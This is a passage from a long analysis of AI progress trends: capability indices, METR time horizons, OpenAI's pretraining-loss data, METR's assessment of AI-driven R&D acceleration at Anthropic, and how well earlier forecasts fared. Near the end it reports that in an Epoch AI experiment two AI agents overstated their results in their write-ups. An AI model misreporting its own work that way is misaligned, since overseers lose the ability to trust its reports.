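| 5 | 150 | 17 hours | 88% |
| 6 | 160 | 68 hours | 95% |

The index rises in a straight line. The time horizon grows exponentially, and it gains 51 hours in the sixth year, three times as much as in the first five years combined. The benchmark score follows an S-curve, gaining seven percentage points in the first year, 23 in each of the third and fourth, and seven again in the sixth. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores might announce a breakthrough in year 3 and a slowdown in year 6, though the model improved by the same amount every year. If the score kept rising by 23 points a year after year 4, it would reach 119% by year 6.

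Each curve becomes straight on a suitable axis. The time horizon doubles twice a year, so its logarithm rises at a constant rate, and the logit of the benchmark score rises by one a year. Whether AI is improving "steadily" or "exponentially" is therefore partly a question of units. The choice of units matters if, for example, an employer pays for work by the hour. But the growth in hours alone can't show that models are gaining ability faster and faster, because in this example going from 17 hours to 68 takes as much new ability as going from one minute to four.

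METR's formula has the same structure as Epoch AI's. Replacing α with β × log₂ H, where H is the 50% time horizon, turns it into

logit p = β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

METR uses the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR determines a task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

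Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis shows that this difference matters little for METR's line. Their rescaled estimates of the models' abilities fit the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, so the abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms. For these models, a straight line of rising ability and an exponential curve of rising task length are the same trend on different scales.

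Nguyen and Fithian point out that the two sets of numbers would not have matched if the relationship between human time and difficulty had been less straight. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes has little effect on the match because each model's ability is estimated from its results on every task. However, both sets of numbers come from the same tasks and the same attempts, so we can't infer from the figure of 0.996 whether the ECI, which uses other tests, follows the same trend.

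Changing the scale can bend a line gradually, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. If two measures depend smoothly on the same ability and one suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, the other must do so at the same moment, whatever its units. We can use this to test whether two graphs show the same thing.

### A break that appears in only one graph

The training of a language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Researchers give it text it has not seen, note the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

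loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is two, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

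Companies rarely publish their models' losses. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published them for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from training ever better predictors, and that companies should use the loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

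Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten.

The ECI has no such corner in early 2026, and neither does the METR Capability Index (MCI), a combined index from METR's November report by Kinniment and colleagues. Noise could hardly hide a change this large. The best ECI score has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so a sevenfold speed-up would mean about 116 points a year, almost six times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Unless something is wrong with the loss data, loss and the capability indices must measure at least partly different things.

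Don't Worry About the Vase's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects several reasons to doubt the loss data. OpenAI admits that its set of test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That would make the early segment too flat and the ratio of seven too high. But the token change would not explain why the loss started to fall quickly two years later.

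### Why loss and capability came apart

Capability had already risen without a matching fall in loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering, accounts for much of the difference.

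In a research note on December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI models' loss, which measures how well they predict text, and their capability scores. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written and editor-reviewed article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes the note. The researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. A model that gets better at using extra output will score higher on benchmarks even if its loss stays the same. Models can vary how much they write on the ECI and the MCI, so both indices reflect this kind of progress, while loss does not. The researchers think the balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models. They call this only a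 possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

This explanation works only if two changes happen to offset each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index rises by 16 points a year, with two from better prediction and 14 from better use of output. If prediction then improves seven times as fast, it contributes 14 points a year. The total stays at 16 only if the contribution from better use of output falls to two at about the same time. This might happen if a company moved its researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but we can't tell from the loss data whether OpenAI did.

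In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how far capability can rise without a lower loss. He‌ studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can measure their loss. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best public models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement (between 35% and 75%) came from something other than better prediction.

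Ivanov's result supports METR's idea that benchmark scores have a second source. It also answers one criticism of OpenAI's graph, that testing on computer code makes recent models look too good because companies now train them more heavily on code. Ivanov got nearly the same result whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or other text. But the sample was only 19 models, and Ivanov cautions that the same share may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

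The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a different explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI was simply recovering from two years in which it had failed to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ordinary improvements its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and then trained larger models with computing power it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough time, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

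If gw is right, extending the steep segment would be a mistake, because a company can catch up only once. The loss fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the 2026 model with a loss of 0.76. That averages 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the rate of the flat segment and less than a third of that of the steep one.

Anthropic's data give gw's account some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. They think this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. A company that never stalled would have less to catch up on. Still, a recovery at OpenAI can't explain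 any speed-up at Anthropic. The two companies also used different test texts, so their curves are not directly comparable.

gw's account and METR's note don't exclude each other. gw explains why OpenAI's loss suddenly fell, while the note explains why the capability indices didn't jump when it did. In either case, a forecaster can't use pretraining loss as a substitute for the ECI or the time horizon, quite apart from the problem that nobody knows in advance which abilities a given loss will bring.

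### What agreement between graphs can prove

Most other graphs agree with one another fairly well. The ECI doesn't use human task times, so METR's estimates of how long tasks take people can't have affected it. If both measures rise steadily, the rise is unlikely to come from errors in those estimates or from the quirks of one benchmark.

Agreement between graphs is weaker evidence when they rely on the same kinds of task. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared four measures to see whether progress had sped up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Separate lines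 for reasoning models and other models fitted these three measures best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The WeirdML results followed a single straight line.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. A program can check most answers in these fields, so AI companies can use similar problems for reinforcement learning, and they have prioritized doing so. Epoch AI warns that tasks that are harder to check may not have seen the same speed-up. WeirdML also involves programming, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It is only weak evidence against a general speed-up because it has about a year of results from before reasoning models.

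The choice of benchmarks can even make an index speed up when the models don't. Suppose that models gain 20 points a year in mathematics and five in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If new mathematics benchmarks then bring mathematics to three quarters of the index, it rises by more than 16 points a year, although the models are improving at the same rate as before. Many benchmarks published after 2024 do test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are best at.

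The ECI and METR's horizons also agree less closely about the 2024 speed-up than they should if they measured the same ability. Epoch AI estimates that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, while progress on METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. These dates and sizes are uncertain because only a few models set a new record in any year.

Both graphs also usually show the "frontier", the best score that any company has reached. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI's frontier by company and found that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025 and then sped up by a similar factor of about two. This fits METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the index, reported in EconoTimes' *METR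 Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). By nostalgebraist's reading, each company sped up once and the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the two breaks in the frontier don't mean that AI now improves four times as fast as it did before 2024.

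## Will the line continue, bend upward or flatten?

The second premise is that the line will continue to the finishing point. Supporting this requires evidence about what raises the scores and reasons to expect more of it, since the line is fitted only to dates and scores.

### What has pushed the line up

Computing power has the longest record. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. Compute that grows fourfold a year grows about a thousandfold in five years, and the cost rises too unless chips get cheaper just as quickly. The post predicts that compute growth will slow after 2030 because sustaining it would cost trillions of dollars.

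A company can also raise its spending all at once. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may have done this with Claude Mythos, which costs about five times as much as earlier models and may be about five times as large. Such a model achieves progress that would otherwise have come later, but the company can't repeat the increase every few months.

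Better algorithms, which Anthropic sometimes calls "compute multipliers", raise effective compute just as more chips do. Cotra points out that researchers find the easy multipliers first, so each new one takes more work. Until recently, staff and computing power grew fast enough to roughly offset this, which kept the line straight. The line would have flattened if these inputs had stayed constant. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that some algorithms may help only in larger training runs. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow progress in algorithms.

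Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems to explain much of the speed-up since 2024. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability as well as a faster rate of improvement. But within the same few months, companies also began to use more compute when models answer questions and to have models write out their reasoning, so the data can't show how much each change contributed.

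This source of growth can run out as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can multiply that by ten while adding little to its total. Once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double, and after that reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the rapid expansion would last "probably not much more than another year". By November, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guessed that the share was already too high to double again. New kinds of checkable task and more efficient ways of checking could still help.

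The newest driver is AI's own help with research, and it is the only one that grows as AI becomes more capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. This help also costs money. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, the 90th-percentile researcher there used $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay sees room for only a few more doublings.

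### Three continuations

The table extends the line from the 27-hour time horizon of November 2026 in three ways. In the first, the doubling time returns at once to METR's old seven months. In the second, it stays at Kinniment and colleagues' 3.6 months. In the third, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months ahead | Flattening | Steady | Accelerating |
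|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 | 49 hours | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 | 89 hours | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| 24 | 290 hours | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 36 | 950 hours | 28,000 hours | no limit |

The last column has no limit because all the remaining doublings fit into 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 36 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a curve like this must fail before its end date, but it can fit well until shortly before then. After six months, the steady and accelerating horizons differ by 5%. METR's intervals for the longest horizons are far wider than that, so its measurements could not distinguish the two by then.

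Epoch AI ran into this problem in its April comparison of curves, including a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite on a definite date. A pair of straight lines predicted best, but several curves that bend upward also did well on each of the three measures that had sped up. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate.

The argument for a steady exponential is that companies have found a new source of progress when an old one weakened. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed for almost three years, yet its models kept improving because of reinforcement learning. Results have also tended to change fairly smoothly even when the inputs changed a lot.

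One argument for acceleration is that better models speed up the research that produces still better models. Cotra gave another in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026). Teams can usually divide very long projects into shorter tasks, so a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. If so, its time horizon would rise sharply with little new skill.

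Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task. If the approach does work, the graph will bend upward even though the models are improving no faster than before. The bend would be good evidence about long software projects, but not about tasks that need a skill the models lack.

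Growth could flatten because of the limits on compute and reinforcement learning. *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would most likely slow in 2026 and return fully to the seven-month trend in 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time in November doesn't show that slowdown yet. Even after a return to the seven-month trend, models would still be roughly two years ahead of the old line, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months makes horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months would.

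Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objects more generally to extending such lines. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A 7.5-pound baby may double its weight in its first four months, but if it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds at the age of 12. Marcus lists several things that could stop AI's growth, including shortages of energy or chips, the limits of training models for particular tests, and problems where no program can check the answer.

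Marcus is right that the doubling must end, but none of the limits on the list comes with a date or a time horizon. We know roughly when babies stop growing because we have seen billions of adults, but nobody has seen AI reach its limit. The trend could stop before or after it reaches full automation, and today's data would look the same whether it stopped at a time horizon of a hundred hours or ten thousand.

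Steady doubling also doesn't prove that the limit is far away. On a logistic curve, the simplest kind with a ceiling, a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its original rate but has only 3.3 doublings left. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the slowdown would become obvious only about a year before growth nearly stopped.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except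 free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

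The public evidence is mainly the 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also reports that the METR team was not unanimous, and that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may have made the later rise look larger.

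Readers can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so seeing it might not settle the matter. But it would let outsiders judge how METR got from a rising index to 80%. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

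Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97.

### Other lines through the same points

The estimated speed-up depends on which models go into the graph and where the line can bend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue along a steeper line.

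dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways and found a middle position. A large jump at Mythos followed by a moderately steeper slope fits the points about as well as METR's single bend. The table compares the results.

| How the analyst drew the line | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| METR, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
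| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate with fewer unreleased models, reported by Mowshowitz | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and then a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

All these lines are steeper than the old one, but they imply different forecasts. After a one-off jump, a forecaster should extend the old slope from a higher starting point, whereas after a lasting change, the gap between the old and new lines keeps widening. METR's steeper line rises by about 29 points a year, so the old slope was about 15. Over two years, the new slope adds about 28 points more than the old one, while a jump adds nothing beyond its initial gain.

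dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. A series of straight segments, each steeper than the last, would amount to faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. But dprkay also warns that the whole pattern may be noise. Two of METR's unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and are probably other versions of them, so the graph may contain fewer independent points than it seems to.

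METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise and mean that part of the acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts the cause. When OpenAI's models made a similar change of pace in 2024, coding agents were still too weak to deserve the credit, so Anthropic may have taken the same step, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year later. METR's view is partly compatible with this, since it thinks other factors were important at the start and that AI now sustains the pace. The next bend could help to separate the explanations. If Anthropic simply took OpenAI's step later, its new line should stay straight, as OpenAI's did. If AI is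 speeding up its own development, the line should steepen again.

### Does the speed-up feed itself?

Cotra estimates that researchers would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Suppose that hardware and algorithms each contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while hardware still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms already supplied two thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range extends down to two to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

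Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, doubling output then takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because ideas have also become harder to find after months of fast progress, Cotra settles on an uplift of roughly ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day.

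In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure: the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up of all their work very unlikely. Either AI's help grew enormously in half a year, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or labor matters more to research than Cotra's formula assumes.

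A large uplift does not by itself mean progress will keep accelerating. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable models. Without faster growth in compute, progress accelerates only if the whole loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

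To illustrate how the stages combine, suppose that each five-point gain on a capability index takes twice as much research effort as the previous one, that compute stays fixed, and that Cotra's square-root rule holds.

- If each gain triples research labor, effort per month rises by a factor of 1.73, and the next gain takes 15% longer.
- If each gain quadruples labor, effort doubles and the pace stays constant.
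- If each gain multiplies labor by five, effort rises by a factor of 2.24, and the next gain takes 11% less time. This is close to the accelerating column in the table above.

In all three cases AI helps a great deal, but only in the last does progress speed up.

Davidson used METR's assessment to reconsider each stage. The first now looks much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large increase in labor. On the second, economists had argued that the scarcer input limits progress, so extra labor would achieve little without extra compute. A doubling of progress without faster compute growth counts against the strict form of that view. It doesn't rule out a compute bottleneck once labor becomes even more plentiful, which Davidson always considered the more plausible worry. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted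 that analysis.

Davidson considers the third stage only slightly stronger, because part of the recent progress may have come from unusually productive reinforcement learning. The same speed-up could be evidence for either the first or the third stage, so someone who doubts that AI caused it has to conclude that research effort yields more progress than people thought.

Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, and thinks it "could go either way". Even if progress didn't keep accelerating, automating AI research would make it two to three times as fast.

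### How earlier forecasts have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, have graded its numerical predictions. In February, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. They revised the figure to about 75%, or 16 months, when more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% of the prediction.

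Results on individual measures varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons, the most famous measure, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model when measured at 80% success, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which contained an error. Whether they grew faster or slower than predicted therefore depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

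In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that AI was speeding up research by less than the scenario had predicted. Nine months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers much sooner than they did in the summer.

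Cotra's error became clear sooner. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but it comes from harder tasks, so we can't use it to judge whether the January forecast or the March correction would have been closer on the tasks Cotra had in mind.

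Forecasters could also make the opposite mistake in 2025, by expecting too much. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had seen fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had shortened to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the long-run trend, but there had been no very large jump, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's central estimate.

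These forecasters were well informed and still misjudged the pace in both directions. Their record favors extrapolation over predictions of a sudden stop, since the lines kept rising, but it gives little reason to trust a particular slope. The forecasts were also tested over short periods. Lifland and Kokotajlo's first grading covered less than a year, and Epoch AI mainly tested its curves on the next six months because the data didn't go back far enough to test much longer periods. The forecasts also overlap and concern the same few companies, so there are fewer independent tests than forecasts.

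At the current pace, ten more doublings would take 36 months. They would take 55 months at 65% of that pace, which the first grading of *AI 2027* would suggest, and 18 months at twice the pace. Both alternatives change only the speed of growth and assume that its causes persist. None of these forecasts has yet been tested by the slowdown in compute that some of their authors expect around the end of the decade.

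## Does success on test tasks carry over to real work?

The third premise is that a model that can complete a test task can also complete a comparable task in a workplace. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, which Epoch AI published in 2025 soon after METR's task-length graph, describes a puzzle about this premise. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) At the time, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about an hour half the time. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still spent part of their day writing them. If METR's results applied to every kind of work, models should already have taken over most short office tasks. The puzzle is harder to explain now that horizons reach 27 hours, because few single office tasks take that long.

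### Why short tasks still need people

People may underuse the AI they have, and some evidence suggests that they misjudge what it can do. In an online challenge to predict which tasks GPT-4 could do, the median participant did worse than they would have by giving every task a 50% chance. But Epoch AI also cites a survey in which 27% of respondents had never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their job, and only 14% said they didn't understand how to use them. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence and puts more weight on differences between test tasks and real work.

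METR's tasks come almost entirely from software, while real work spans many fields. Measuring a different field would have produced a very different graph. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. That estimate relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time, but nobody would have concluded from it that those computers could do a day's office work.

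Horizons also vary among tasks on an ordinary computer. OSWorld is a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, and the best model in 2025 a little over 40%. METR's formula would have predicted about 95% for a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6. Epoch AI expected models to pass 85% on OSWorld by the end of that year, so such a gap can close quickly.

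In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Task length is also not always a good guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, the price of a job should roughly track the hours it takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and the models' success, and Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, doesn't know why.

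Reliability matters too, since a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. But even a perfectly reliable model would often lack the context it needs to answer emails. A writer at Epoch AI went through emails received over the previous year and asked what had kept AI from answering them. To reply to one about a job, a model would have to know whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free to talk. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what two people had said to each other weeks before. A calendar is easy to share with a model, but to share conversations, someone would have to record them, store them securely and persuade everyone involved to accept it.

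The time a worker takes to do an office task leaves out the months they spent learning the job. An email takes ten minutes only for someone who already knows the people and the project. A stranger might need two hours to find out what to write, or might never find out. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because they are self-contained. The contractors whose times METR measured had never seen the tasks, so the instructions had to include whatever a stranger would need.

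Context also matters when jobs are split into small steps. Any job can in principle be split into one-second steps, but the ability to do every one-second task would not be enough to run the whole economy. Someone would still have to decide what information each step needs from the others and trace a bad result back to the step that caused it, which can be harder than doing the original job.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure such differences by counting how many of 16 "messiness" factors each task had, such as an environment that changes during the work or a result that a program can't fully score. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. The similar pace is encouraging for forecasters, but none of the tasks had more than half of the factors, and much real work has more.

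### Tasks that need judgment

Tasks that a program can check are convenient for both testing and reinforcement learning, so benchmarks over-represent the tasks that companies train AI for most heavily.

METR says that it, like most test developers, mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. If the developers guess well, scores rise soon afterwards. Developers rarely include work that nobody expects a model to do within two years, so the graph doesn't show the lack of progress on that work.

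Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of the missing kind in METR's November update, choosing ones that matter for automating AI research but require judgment. Newsroom America describes two of them in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

In one task, models had to devise new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a central part of METR's work, and a poor design may look reasonable until someone has spent weeks building it. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. However, METR grades newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". The two results are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without METR wanting to use it.

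In the other test, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports no comparison with earlier models on this test, so only the evaluation-design test shows a change over time.

The change in that test is some evidence that models' judgment has improved. But two grades a year apart can't be extrapolated like a time horizon, because nobody knows how much ability separates "clearly below" from "borderline above", or how much more a model would need before METR used its designs. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Experts have to judge each result, which is slow, and their standards may shift as they get used to better work.

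METR limits some of its conclusions to tasks with checkable answers. In its November summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's results in a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. For the previous version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had also used a test of conceptual argument and Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

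### Can models invent a training method?

Research contains both kinds of task. A program can often measure whether a new method works, but someone has to think of the method first. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI agents could do this first step. The experiment used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Agents that had never seen the paper on this technique had to find their own training method that brought as large an improvement, and they could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

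GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 70, for example, the models would have raised it to 53 and 50.4. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. According to the article's subtitle, AI can't automate research yet "but it will claim otherwise". Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method. They already knew of that method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent one.

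The agents did poorly because they lacked a good enough idea of what to try, not because they lacked feedback, since they could measure how well each attempt worked. This may be why models can excel at the training-speed competition, which gives them a working program and a number to improve, and still do poorly when they have to come up with a new approach.

However, the human standard was high, because Epoch AI compared the agents with a method that had succeeded and led to a paper. Most ideas researchers try don't get that far. A fairer test would give several researchers the same problem and budget without showing them the answer. If they typically reached 10% of the gain, GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% would look quite good. The experiment also covers only one method, and both companies have since released stronger models.

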